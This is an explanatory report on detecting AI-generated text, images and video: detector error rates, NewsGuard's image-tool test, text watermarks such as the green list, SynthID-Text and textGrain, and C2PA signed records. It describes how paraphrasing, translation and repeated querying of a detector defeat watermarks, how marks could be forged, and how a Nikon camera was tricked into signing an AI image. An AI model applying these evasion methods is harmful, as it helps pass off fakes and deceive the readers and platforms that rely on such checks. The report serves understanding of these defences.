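Pangram missed 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites and 6.5% of GPT-5's. It also missed 45% of rewrites in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences. Yet in Epoch AI's test, the same version of Pangram missed none of the 297 texts written from simple prompts. The difference probably comes partly from the task. Nakajima and Mizuno's models were restating a human scientist's points in a short and rigid format, while Epoch AI's models made up their own content. (Pangram has since retired this version.)

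Scientific writing was also the hardest genre for detectors in Epoch AI's test. When the institute asked models to imitate a particular author, Pangram missed 10% of the texts, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. The three detectors missed 24% to 29% of the scientific texts. In *SnapJudge* (2026), which presents a rival detector, Pangram 4 caught 66% of AI-written mathematical proofs from their plain text at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 88% from the underlying LaTeX code. Tools that promise to disguise AI text affect some detectors more than others. Jabarian and Imas found that one such tool made GPTZero miss about half or more of AI passages in most categories, but had little effect on Pangram.

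Detectors can be accurate even on short texts. The Amazon reviews in Jabarian and Imas's collection averaged 80 words. With thresholds tuned to these texts, which overstates every detector's accuracy, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of the human reviews and missed at most 0.5% of the AI ones. On reviews of under 50 words, it wrongly flagged 1.9% and missed at most 1.5%, while GPTZero wrongly flagged 3% and missed up to 13%. A detector could therefore give a site useful evidence even about the four-sentence kettle review, if the buyer had pasted in a chatbot's text unchanged.

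### Edited text and mixed authorship

Many texts are partly human and partly AI-written, and a detector's percentage is easy to mistake for the share written by AI. According to NeurIPS (2026), a leading AI conference, the detector Pangram cuts a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words and gives each a probability of containing AI text. It flags every window above 0.75, and its score is the percentage of windows flagged. A score of 100% therefore means that the software flagged every window, though each may still contain some human-written sentences.

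NeurIPS required position papers to be substantially human-written, with AI used only for copy-editing and similar changes. The share of submissions scoring 100% was 28.2% with the detector's default windows and 2.2% with windows of about 100 words. Smaller windows locate AI use more precisely but detect it less well. On ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, the average score fell from 100% to 91% with 100-word windows and to 62% with 50-word windows. The organisers chose 100-word windows. They rejected 178 papers outright and asked for evidence of how another 123 had been written. Some of the rejections were based partly on authors' own declarations about AI use.

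Before doing so, the organisers had GPT-5.5 edit passages from ten papers published in 2022. Pangram flagged none that the model had only proofread or lightly copy-edited, and none in which it had written 20% or less. This is reassuring, but the sample was only ten passages, and 张 describes a test by *Nature* that had a different result. The research integrity director of the publisher Frontiers had drafted an article herself, had an AI polish it, and then had people edit it again. An older version of Pangram scored it 100% AI, and Pangram 4 scored it 96%. The results may conflict because "polishing" can mean anything from fixing commas to replacing most of the wording.

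Researchers cannot count a detector's errors without an agreed definition of AI-written text. In Desai and colleagues' collections, a human text counts as AI prose once it has passed through a language model, even where the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of change. Desai and colleagues left Pangram out of this part of the comparison because the two definitions can give the same document different labels.

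"Mixed" verdicts also need careful interpretation. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays written before ChatGPT. Both had very low false positive rates for the label "AI", but much higher rates when "mixed" also counted as AI. For GPTZero, accepting low-confidence verdicts as well raised the rate about tenfold. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), the two detectors disagreed on 118 of 1,000 articles, even with "mixed" counted as AI for GPTZero. Pangram labeled 108 of these articles AI while GPTZero labeled them human.

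Measuring the editing directly is more informative. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word and combines the scores to measure the extent of the editing, its intensity and its overall amount. Light changes throughout a text can produce the same overall amount as heavy changes to one paragraph, so a single percentage cannot distinguish them.

Desai and colleagues assess separately whether a story's prose and its ideas came from AI. For some of their test stories, people wrote up an AI's plot in their own words. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of these stories, and Gemini 4 Argon in only 30%. Both correctly judged that people had written the prose. Whether such a story counts as AI-made depends on whether the person asking cares about the ideas or the prose.

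### How image and video detectors work

A digital camera's sensor leaves faint noise in a photo, and the camera's processing creates regular relationships between neighbouring pixels. Many image generators instead build a picture by enlarging a compact internal representation, which can leave weak repeating patterns. A detector can make these traces easier to find by filtering out the visible scene, or by converting the image into spatial frequencies, where a repeating pattern shows up as a peak.

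Such traces can show that a picture is AI-generated even when it has no visible mistakes. But resizing and compression, which many platforms apply to every upload, can weaken or erase them. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, notes that edits and reduced quality can cause errors in both image and voice detectors.

A detector's accuracy also depends on what is in the image. In *TextFake* (2026), which tests detectors on images containing writing in 28 languages, the average accuracy of three specialised detectors ranged from 86% for Burmese to 49% for Swahili. For English it was 57.5%, not far above guessing. *TextFake* suggests that generators were trained on so much English lettering that they draw it with few telltale flaws.

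Other methods look for physical inconsistencies. Shadows from one lamp should all point back to it, and a reflection should match the object in front of the mirror. In video, lips should fit the sounds, and an object that passes behind another should reappear unchanged. A person can check this kind of evidence, and it often survives compression. But these inconsistencies disappear as generators improve, and the methods cannot detect a fake that has no visible mistakes.

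Most commercial tools rely mainly on classifiers trained on large collections of real and generated images. A classifier may pick up traces left by the generator and odd shadows, but also irrelevant differences, such as the file format if all the real examples came from one source. A video detector can score single frames and combine the results, or analyze how the picture changes from frame to frame. The user usually sees only a confidence score, and the ADM+S Centre points out that most tools do not explain it.

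### NewsGuard's test of five image tools

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested such tools on pictures people argue about. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) took 15 authentic images of the war between the United States and Iran from sources such as Reuters, the *New York Times* and Google Earth. Using ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, they made a light edit of each image, which improved the lighting and blurred the background, and a heavy edit, which changed the meaning, for example by adding a missile strike or swapping flags. They ran all 45 images through the free or cheapest version of each of five tools and counted a score of 50% or more as a verdict of AI.

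| Tool | Authentic images called AI | Light edits called AI | Heavy edits called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 40% (6 of 15) | 93% | 80% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% (3) | 80% | 93% |
| AI or Not | 7% (1) | 87% | 100% |
| Hive | 0% | 27% | 73% or 60% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |

(NewsGuard gives Hive's result for heavy edits both as nine images, which would be 60%, and as 73.33%, which would be 11.)

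The tools labeled authentic images AI-generated 13.33% of the time. Hive and Sightengine, the two that never did so, missed more heavy edits than any of the others. The usual trade-off between false positives and missed edits did not hold for every tool. AI or Not caught every heavy edit with only one false positive, and ScamAI did worse on both measures. The tools' verdicts differed on 35 of the 45 images, so checking a second tool would often have left a user more confused.

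Fifteen photographs are a very small sample. ScamAI's six errors are compatible with an actual false positive rate anywhere from about 16% to 68%, and even a tool with no errors could have a rate of around 20%. War photographs may also be unusually hard to classify. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that resizing, compression, blur, high contrast and odd lighting can all cause false positives, and that pictures from conflict zones often have several of these features. The audit is therefore weak evidence for the exact ranking of the tools, but it shows that tools sold to the public can flag authentic news photographs as AI-generated. Social media users have already cited a Hive score of 96.9% to dismiss a genuine video of Israel's prime minister.

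### When an edited photograph counts as AI-made

Whether the results for light edits are correct depends on the definition of "made with AI". ScamAI's co-founder told NewsGuard that its model counts any AI filter on a real image as AI manipulation. By that definition, its 93% is nearly perfect. Sightengine's founder said that its basic model is meant to flag images that are fully generated or heavily edited, so the company intends the figure to be low. Blachez and colleagues found no industry consensus on the definition, and the tools do not show how much editing causes an image to be labeled AI.

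A threshold would be hard to set even if the companies wanted one. Counting any use of AI would include many ordinary phone photographs, because phones now use machine learning to reduce noise and sharpen detail. Measuring the share of changed pixels gives odd results, because brightening a picture alters nearly all of them without changing its meaning. One of NewsGuard's heavy edits only added the words "No Kings" to a missile, which altered a small part of the picture but changed its political meaning. Three tools classified that image as AI-generated and two classified it as real.

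Most viewers probably care whether an edit changes a picture's meaning, but a detector that looks for generator traces does not measure that. AI editing tools often regenerate the whole picture even when the user asks for a small change, so a harmless edit and a deceptive one can leave similar traces. If the kettle's buyer uses AI to brighten a photograph of her kitchen and another seller uses it to edit out a crack in the lid, a detector may well give both photographs the same score.

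## Watermarks hidden in AI output

A watermark is a signal deliberately added to AI output that readers and viewers cannot see but someone with the key can test for. Without one, a detector has to rely on whatever differences already exist between AI and human content.

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, with no hidden characters added. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with either "overcast" or "grey". A language model normally uses a random number to choose between such words. A watermarking model instead computes the number from a secret key and the few preceding words. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the text matches them more often than expected by chance.

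### The green-list test

The version that is easiest to follow is the green list, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. It works roughly as follows, according to Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*:

1. The generator combines the key with the preceding word or words to get a pseudorandom number, which looks random but is always the same for the same inputs.
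2. That number divides the model's whole vocabulary into a green list and a red list. After a different word, the division is different.
3. The generator adds a fixed amount to the model's raw score for every green word, which makes green words somewhat more likely, and then picks the next word as usual.
4. To test a text, the detector uses the key to rebuild the lists at each position and counts the green words.

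Suppose half the vocabulary is green, and green and red words are equally likely at some point in a sentence. Adding 0.62 to the green words' scores multiplies the odds of a green word by about 1.86, which raises its chance from 50% to 65%.

A text written without the key has no connection to the lists, so its share of green words should be close to γ, the green share of the vocabulary. The test measures how far the actual number of green words, G, exceeds the expected number in a text of T words, counted in standard deviations:

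z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If γ is 0.5 and 130 of 200 words are green, z is 30/7.07, or 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked passage in 50,000 would score that high by chance. If somebody then replaces half of the words with unmarked ones, the 100 remaining marked words contain about 65 green ones and the 100 new words about 50. The total falls to 115 and z to 2.1, a score that about one unmarked passage in 50 would reach by chance. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% requires a z of about 2.3, so it would miss a typical passage edited this way.

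Unlike the detectors in the previous section, this test has a false positive rate that depends on the threshold and not on how the author writes, because a plain or predictable style doesn't make anyone more likely to match a secret list. Nemecek and colleagues point out that the high error rates for non-native English writers therefore don't carry over directly to watermarks. An operator can also reduce false accusations by raising the threshold. At z = 4, the test would wrongly flag about one unmarked passage in 30,000, but it would also miss more watermarked passages that are short or edited.

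### Short, factual and exact text

The score grows with the square root of the length. If 65% of the words are green, 50 words give a z of 2.1, 200 words give 4.2 and 800 words give 8.5. A four-sentence kettle review has perhaps 50 words. Even if a chatbot wrote every word and nobody changed any, the review would provide no more evidence than the 200-word passage with half its words replaced.

The watermark also depends on the model having a real choice of words. If the only suitable green word has a 1% chance, the boost from the earlier example raises it to just 1.8%. Anthropic gives two examples where there is no choice, the title of Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica", and the sum "2 + 2 =", where it has to be 4. The watermark can't affect the wording in such places, which are common in computer code because a different term might break the program.

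If a writer asks a chatbot to correct only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words remain the writer's own, and the corrections may be too few for a detector to find the watermark. When a chatbot translates a text, it chooses every word, so the whole translation carries the watermark even though a person wrote the original.

### How SynthID-Text differs

The green list makes some words more likely than the model alone would. Another family of schemes leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and changes only the source of the randomness used to pick words. Anthropic traces the idea to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, works this way in its standard configuration.

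SynthID-Text picks each word by a tournament. The generator draws several candidates from the model's own distribution, and a likely word may be drawn more than once. The key and the preceding words give each candidate a pseudorandom number called a g-value. The generator compares the candidates in pairs, and the one with the higher g-value advances to the next round. More rounds produce a stronger mark. The detector recomputes the g-values of the words in a text and averages them.

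A simplified tournament has one round, two candidates and g-values of either 0 or 1. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% chance of being drawn. If the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, "grey" wins only when both draws are "grey", so "overcast" wins 75% of the time. In other contexts the key will favour "grey" to the same degree, so over many contexts each word still appears half the time. But the average g-value of the chosen words rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

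If "overcast" has a 99% chance and "grey" only 1%, most tournaments are between two copies of "overcast", and the average g-value rises only to about 0.505. That signal is about 25 times weaker, and since the score grows with the square root of the length, a detector would need more than 600 times as many such words to reach the same confidence.

Google compared watermarked and ordinary answers in nearly 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot and found no difference in users' ratings, but it reported only totals. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 open-ended questions, they generated one watermarked answer and two ordinary ones. Adding the watermark changed a standard measure of fluency by 0.3% on each model, while changing only the random seed shifted it by 1.5% on Llama.

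With the watermark, 61.8% of Gemma's programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% without it. For Llama, the figures were 60.7% and 63.8%, a small but probably real loss. The watermark was nearly undetectable in code, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.57, and between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without it. These results suggest that watermarking code is a bigger problem for people trying to detect the watermark than for programmers, who had objected that it would spoil their code.

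### What textGrain is

OpenAI has a text watermark called textGrain. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, a page on the company's website dated October 5, 2026, presents the watermark as a response to the EU's AI Act and describes the technology as early, "with significant limitations".

Its main idea is to limit how much of the model's randomness the key uses up. In some earlier schemes, such as Aaronson's, the key and the preceding words fully determine the next word, so the same prompt tends to produce the same answer. Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, told 樊 (2026) of *China Science Daily* how the alternative works, using another sentence about the weather. The model gives "warm" and "cold" a 50% chance each. Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the chance of each word is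 still 50%, but someone who knows the key can detect the shift.

Entropy, the standard measure of randomness, can quantify that tilt. An even choice between two words has an entropy of 1 bit and a 70–30 choice has 0.88 bits, so a key that tilts the choice from even to 70–30 uses about 12% of the randomness. An entropy budget caps this percentage. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes how textGrain works within such a budget. It uses the key and the preceding words to sort the vocabulary into blocks and give each block a pseudorandom score. The generator then shifts probability toward high-scoring blocks as far as the budget allows, while ensuring that the shifts cancel out on average. The detector recomputes the score of each word in a text, transforms the scores and adds them up.

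The table compares the published detection rates at a 1% false positive rate. The textGrain figures come from OpenAI, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

| Watermark | Material | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, tested by Nemecek and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, general questions | 39% | 59% |
| SynthID-Text, tested by Nemecek and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, general questions | 39% | 56% |
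| textGrain, tested by OpenAI | Psychology content | about 80% | about 95% |

(Two hundred tokens are about 150 English words.) These figures can't be used to rank the two methods, because the models and material were different and Nemecek and colleagues used the simplest detector for SynthID-Text, although its public release also includes a trained one. OpenAI said that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested, including SynthID, but Rijo found no figures for the comparison. OpenAI also said that detection was substantially worse for mathematics.

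Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that the entropy budget, at least as textGrain implements it, makes detection harder when text is very predictable. They consider a text of n words in which a share of about n^−p still carries the watermark after editing, while the model's freedom of choice at each word shrinks like n^−q. As n grows, no detector can find textGrain's watermark unless p + q < ½, while Aaronson's scheme requires only 2p + q < 1. If the model has plenty of choice, q is zero and both conditions become p < ½. If the text is unedited, p is zero, and textGrain becomes undetectable once q passes ½, while Aaronson's scheme remains detectable until q reaches 1.

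The paper also constructs a toy watermark that uses the same amount of entropy as textGrain and remains detectable where textGrain does not. It concludes that the loss comes from how textGrain is built, since the key can choose among only a fixed number of patterns for tilting the probabilities, and not from having a budget. The theorem describes what happens as texts become very long and compares textGrain with schemes other than SynthID, so it is compatible with OpenAI's claim and has little bearing on an ordinary 300-word passage.

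### What rewriting does

OpenAI's tests show that modest editing weakens the watermark. According to 樊, textGrain's detector caught 92% of 400-token passages before editing. It caught 66% after one word in ten was replaced with a synonym, and 17% after one in four.

The detection rate falls more than the loss of the replaced words alone would cause. If the scores follow a bell curve and each replacement removes only that word's contribution, the detector should still catch about 85% of the passages after the lighter edit and 68% after the heavier one. The most likely explanation is that each word choice depends on the words before it, so changing one word also makes the detector compute the wrong values for the next few unchanged words. The earlier green-list example avoided this problem by replacing half of the text in one continuous stretch.

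Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its watermark completely and that replacing every word will. It has published no detection rates for different amounts of editing, so outsiders can't tell how much editing defeats its detector. Nemecek and colleagues review tests of similar watermarks and report that marked passages mixed into human writing often remain detectable if enough marked words survive, but that paraphrasing by another model weakens the signal substantially and translation destroys it. They also cite a theoretical result that no watermark that preserves the text's quality can withstand an attacker who can generate rewrites and judge how good they are.

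A text watermark is therefore most useful against people who paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged. Li told 樊 that unchanged answers are the main thing textGrain can catch at present. That may still cover a large group, since many students, reviewers and sellers don't try to hide their use of AI. But when people have been warned that somebody will check, fewer of them are likely to leave the text unchanged, which would lower the true positive rate.

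### Who marks text, and who can check it

Google has watermarked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. Its public detector software for SynthID-Text classifies text as watermarked, unwatermarked or uncertain.

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text with a version of SynthID-Text. The policy covers models launched on or after August 2, and Anthropic has since added the watermark to many older ones. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and warns that six of the older ones may not mark text reliably under some developer settings. Users cannot turn the watermark off, and it applies worldwide, including to Claude models accessed through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic said it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

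Rijo reports that OpenAI planned to watermark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks of the October announcement. Business customers who build on its models can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. The lack of a watermark in an American customer's review is therefore very weak evidence that ChatGPT didn't write it.

OpenAI had been reluctant for years to watermark ChatGPT's output. Willison (2024) quotes a report on internal OpenAI documents about an April 2023 survey of ChatGPT users. In it, 69% of users expected cheating detection to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. Willison concluded that watermarking by one company alone was ineffective and bad for business, since anybody who wanted to cheat could use a different tool. The EU's duty to mark AI output has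 weakened the business objection, because the main competitors now face the same rule in Europe, but people who want to cheat can still switch to a tool without a watermark.

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their text detectors. Anthropic's is in private preview for regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, along with some businesses that must check their own Claude output. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations and decides case by case. A shopping site that wants to screen customer reviews does not fit either company's criteria well.

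OpenAI has cited the risk of missed marks and false positives as its reason for restricting access. Another reason, Li told 樊, is that an attacker with unlimited access could keep rewording a text and resubmitting it until the detector found nothing. This is a serious concern, but restricting access also means that few of the people who have to judge a particular text can run the test. Nemecek and colleagues point out that someone whose own writing has set off the detector would also have to dispute the result through the company that produced it.

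A site with access to every detector would still have to run each one separately, because each company uses its own method and keys, and its detector recognises only its own mark. If the site ran three independent detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, and flagged any text that tested positive on at least one, it would wrongly flag about 3% of human texts. To lower that rate, it would need stricter thresholds, and would then miss more short watermarked texts.

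Companies' privacy claims about their watermarks are hard to verify. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that could identify a user, an organisation or a conversation, and OpenAI says its detector reports only whether it found a watermark. Nothing in the published method contradicts these claims. But a company could give each customer a different key and identify which customer generated a text by checking which key matches. According to Nemecek and colleagues, no outside test could distinguish this from a single shared key. They recommend an independent audit of how companies manage their keys, but no accredited body yet exists to do one.

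### SynthID in images and sound

In images, SynthID makes invisible changes to the pixels, which a matching detector can read. Image watermarks are more practical than text watermarks because an image can hold far more small, unnoticed changes than a short text, and it usually stays more or less recognisable when copied. They are also more durable than a signed record attached to the file, which a screenshot does not copy.

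SynthID began as Google's system, but other companies have started to use it. OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (May 19, 2026) that it was adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API. It extended this to audio on July 31. Anyone can use OpenAI's checking tool, which looks for both SynthID and signed records, though at launch it covered only OpenAI's output.

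On October 7, Google launched a standalone SynthID Detector. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, described it as a way to identify content made with Google's AI or its industry partners' tools. Because the mark is shared and the detector is public, one check can cover several companies, which solves part of the problem that text watermarks still have. The check does not cover generators from companies that have not joined.

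Four cases from 2026 show that watermark checks can help or mislead. A SynthID watermark exposed a hoax about the US senator Mitch McConnell, but The Intercept in January, the fact-checking site Lead Stories in July and the British fact-checkers Full Fact in October all found failures in SynthID checks. The problem Lead Stories found has since been fixed.

A check can fail because of the watermarking system or because of the interface that reports the result, and these problems need different remedies. The watermarking system can fail if the generator never embedded a mark, if editing or compression has made the mark unreadable, or if the detector finds a pattern that isn't there. The interface can fail if a chatbot or web page words a correct result badly, answers without running the test, or reports "no SynthID found" as "this photograph is real".

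Submitting exactly the same file again can help distinguish a missing mark from a fault in the software that reads or reports it. The mark cannot have changed between attempts, so if the answers differ, the software must be responsible. A company can repair that software for pictures already in circulation, but it cannot add a missing mark to copies that people have saved. A journalist who wants to rely on a SynthID result should therefore keep the original file and record the detector's own output, not only a chatbot's summary of it.

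### What a missing mark proves

Finding a watermark in a file is fairly strong evidence that a particular company's AI processed it, as long as false positives are rare, but the lack of a watermark is much weaker evidence that the company's AI did not process it.

If half of 1,000 images are AI-made and 57% of those yield a readable mark, a detector finds 285 marks and misses the other 215 AI-made images. The 500 real photographs have no marks either, so the detector finds no mark in 715 images, of which 215, or 30%, are AI-made. Finding no mark therefore lowers the probability that an image is AI-made from 50% to 30%, which is some evidence but a poor basis for calling the image authentic.

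In general, if b is the base rate and r is the share of AI-made images with a readable mark, and if real photographs never appear to have one, then

probability that an unmarked image is AI-made = b(1 − r) / (b(1 − r) + 1 − b)

| Base rate | Unmarked images that are AI-made if r = 57% | Unmarked images that are AI-made if r = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 30% | 9% |
| 80% | 63% | 29% |

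The proportion of AI images that a detector can identify by watermark, r, depends on both the share of images that carry the mark and how well the mark survives. If 60% of AI images come from companies that use the mark and the detector can read 95% of those marks, r is only 57%. A more durable watermark could raise r to 60% at most, and any further increase would require more companies to use watermarks.

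An average value of r can also be misleading in the cases that matter most. Someone posting an AI picture as a joke will probably use whatever tool is handy, but someone who wants to pass off a fake as evidence has a reason to choose a generator that doesn't add a mark. So r is likely to be lower for deceptive images than for AI images in general. If r is zero, a missing mark doesn't change the probability at all.

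If OpenAI's checking tool finds neither a watermark nor a signed record in an image, it rightly reports no conclusion about whether OpenAI's tools made the image. Anthropic gives a similar warning about text and lists several innocent reasons for a missing mark, including a very short passage or a model that did not yet support marking.

### Unmarked models and misplaced marks

Open-weight models are the largest gap that better watermarks are unlikely to close. Their developers publish the model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Text watermarks such as SynthID-Text and textGrain are part of the software that picks each word from the model's probabilities, not part of the model, and whoever runs the model controls that software. A developer can recommend a watermark, and a website that offers the model can apply one, but a private user doesn't have to. Detectors for Claude's or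 ChatGPT's watermark won't find anything in that user's text.

A watermark can also mislead without being forged. If the kettle's buyer writes an honest review in Polish and has Claude translate it, the English version carries a full watermark. Anthropic says a detected mark means Claude may have processed the content, and that the ideas, the data or even the original text may have come from elsewhere. Li likewise told 樊 that textGrain cannot distinguish text an AI wrote alone from a human draft an AI polished.

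The same can happen to pictures. Editing a real photograph with an AI tool may add a genuine watermark, even if the edit only brightens the image. Someone who wants the public to doubt the photograph could then point to the watermark, and the detector's result would be correct, because an AI tool did process that copy. Comparing the marked copy with an earlier, unmarked one would be a better test than running the detector again.

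A separate risk is that someone who learned enough about a watermark's pattern could forge it, writing or editing a text to match the pattern and so attributing the text to a company's AI. A European Commission (2026) study of text-marking techniques includes the difficulty of learning and forging a mark in its definition of reliability. If embedding and detection share a secret key, preventing forgery is hard to reconcile with open checking, because anyone who can run the detector independently also has the key needed to imitate the mark. Nemecek and colleagues mention schemes that avoid this conflict by having the company embed the watermark with a private key and letting anyone verify it with a public key that cannot be used to make new marks.

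## Signed records of where a file came from

A signed record can show which camera took a photograph, when it was taken and which program later cropped it, while a watermark usually shows little more than which company's AI processed a file. The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and the BBC. It covers real photographs as well as AI output. The records are called Content Credentials, and the technical term for them is manifests.

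### One photograph from camera to viewer

C2PA relies on three common cryptographic tools. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the code. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. A certificate is a statement, signed by a recognised authority, that a public key belongs to a particular company or product.

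Suppose the kettle's buyer photographs it with a camera that supports the standard. The steps below follow an explanation by C2PA (2025).

1. The camera computes a hash of the picture and puts it into a manifest, along with statements such as "created".
2. The camera signs the manifest with its private key and attaches its certificate. If it is online, it can also get a signed time stamp from an independent service.
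3. The buyer crops the picture in Photoshop, so the camera's hash no longer matches the file. Photoshop checks the camera's manifest, keeps it as part of the history, and adds a new manifest with a new hash and signature.
4. A viewer's software computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the newest manifest. It then checks the signature, and whether the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list.

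The viewer has only the cropped file and can't check the original, so the link back to the camera depends on Photoshop having checked it properly. Apple (2026) gives this as one reason for building a different system, since a failure anywhere in the editing chain can compromise the record and the viewer can't detect it.

### What a valid record proves

A valid record proves that the holder of a particular key signed its statements and that the file has not changed since. According to the news standards body IPTC (2026), C2PA now lets only hardware and software tools sign manifests, so the signer is normally a product. A newspaper that wants to vouch for a picture adds a separate identity statement, signed with a second certificate. The record on the kettle photograph would name the camera and Photoshop, but not necessarily the buyer.

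C2PA says that any change to a file invalidates its record. But *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the specifications, also finds no guarantee that checking tools will notice changes to ordinary metadata outside the record, or that two approved tools will agree on whether a record is valid. A date should therefore count for more if it is inside the signed record.

None of these checks tests whether the scene was real. The seller's friend could borrow a kettle, photograph it on his own counter and get a record that passes them all. C2PA says that its records do not establish whether the stated history is true.

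### How files lose their records

Taking a screenshot of a picture can remove its record. Converting, resizing or uploading the picture can also destroy it, according to OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026). In a quick test by The Decoder, the download button in OpenAI's video app Sora kept the record, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without one.

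For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025), reporters made a clip with Sora and confirmed that its record included OpenAI's name and the words "Created using Generative AI". They posted the clip to eight large platforms with the default settings, and all eight removed the record. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip wasn't real, in a description they had to click to open, and the notice did not mention AI.

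One clip can't show how often records survive, and photographs might have kept theirs more often. But platforms process most uploads automatically, so the reporters' eight results probably weren't exceptions. TikTok and LinkedIn had both said in 2024 that they would use these records to label AI video.

More recent evidence shows that some platforms read the record before discarding it. IPTC reported in July 2026 that TikTok automatically labels uploads whose records mark them as AI-generated, and that LinkedIn puts a "cr" pin on pictures with valid records. Clicking the pin shows which tool made the picture and who owns the certificate. But the copy LinkedIn displays no longer contains the record, so users can't check it with an independent tool and have to trust LinkedIn's reading.

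Even when a website keeps the record, browsers don't show it by default, so readers need a plugin such as Adobe's extension for Chrome to see it. The blog post *C2PA Investigations* (2025) describes how hard it was to find even one suitable photograph online that still had its record. It also points out that removing metadata is arguably a sensible default on social media, because metadata can expose private information.

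### The Nikon revocation

A signed record can also survive and be wrong. In August 2025 Nikon announced signing for its Z6III camera, its first product with the feature. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that by September 4, Adam Horshack, a contributor to the website Nikon Rumors, had found a way to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken.

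The trick used the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which blends two frames and lets the user pick the first one from the memory card. Horshack inserted a card holding a picture from a second Z6III that had no signing certificate, then took the second frame with the lens cap on. The black frame added nothing visible, so the result was the old picture with a valid new signature. It passed the online checking tool run by the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard.

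That picture was a photograph of a screenshot. Horshack then converted an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane into Nikon's raw file format, and the camera signed an exact digital copy of it, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The cryptography worked correctly both times. The fault was that the camera signed data that had not come from its own sensor.

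Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon suspended the service and then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. The suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates. Revocation also affects certificates already installed, but only if checking tools look up whether a certificate is still valid. heise's *Photo news* noted that other checking sites continued to accept the fake images. Revoking every certificate may also cast doubt on genuine photographs signed by the same cameras.

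A camera without such a flaw can still photograph a screen. If a seller displays an AI-generated kettle on a good monitor and photographs it, the record that a camera took the picture will be correct.

### Stolen and misused keys

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), by Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, describes a more general weakness. A certificate is only as trustworthy as the device that holds the private key. In a data centre, the key is behind many layers of security, and the administrators have good reason to protect it. On a personal computer, the owner can modify any program, including the one that writes the record, and may be able to make an unauthorised program use the key. Phones are easier to secure, because Android and iOS can detect tampering with the system.

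In one scenario, an attacker takes a screenshot of an AI-generated image, adds a statement that a camera captured it, and signs the result with a certificate stolen from someone's device. A checking tool will reject the record only if someone has reported the theft and the tool's trust list is up to date. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites similar attacks in which someone removes a genuine record and attaches a new one with altered statements.

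Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't support high-confidence results unless it has secure hardware for signing. C2PA addresses this by writing a security level into each certificate. This should help experts, but in January 2026 there was still no guidance on how to show the level to the public. A viewer who sees the same pin on two pictures can't tell whether they came from well-protected or poorly protected cameras.

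### Support in 2026 and Apple's alternative

Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with C2PA in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Most of the entries below come from IPTC's July 2026 product survey. The note on Meta comes from Indicator's audit of platform labels, and the description of Anthropic's practice comes from Anthropic itself.

| Product | Who supports C2PA | Limits |
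|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Leica, Nikon, Canon, Sony | High-end models; Leica and Nikon use older versions, and Canon's system is meant for news organisations |
| Phones | Google Pixel, Samsung Galaxy S25 | Samsung signs images edited with AI |
| AI generators | OpenAI, Google, Adobe, Microsoft, Anthropic | Meta does not seem to sign images and video from meta.ai |
| Browsers | None by default | Readers need a plugin |
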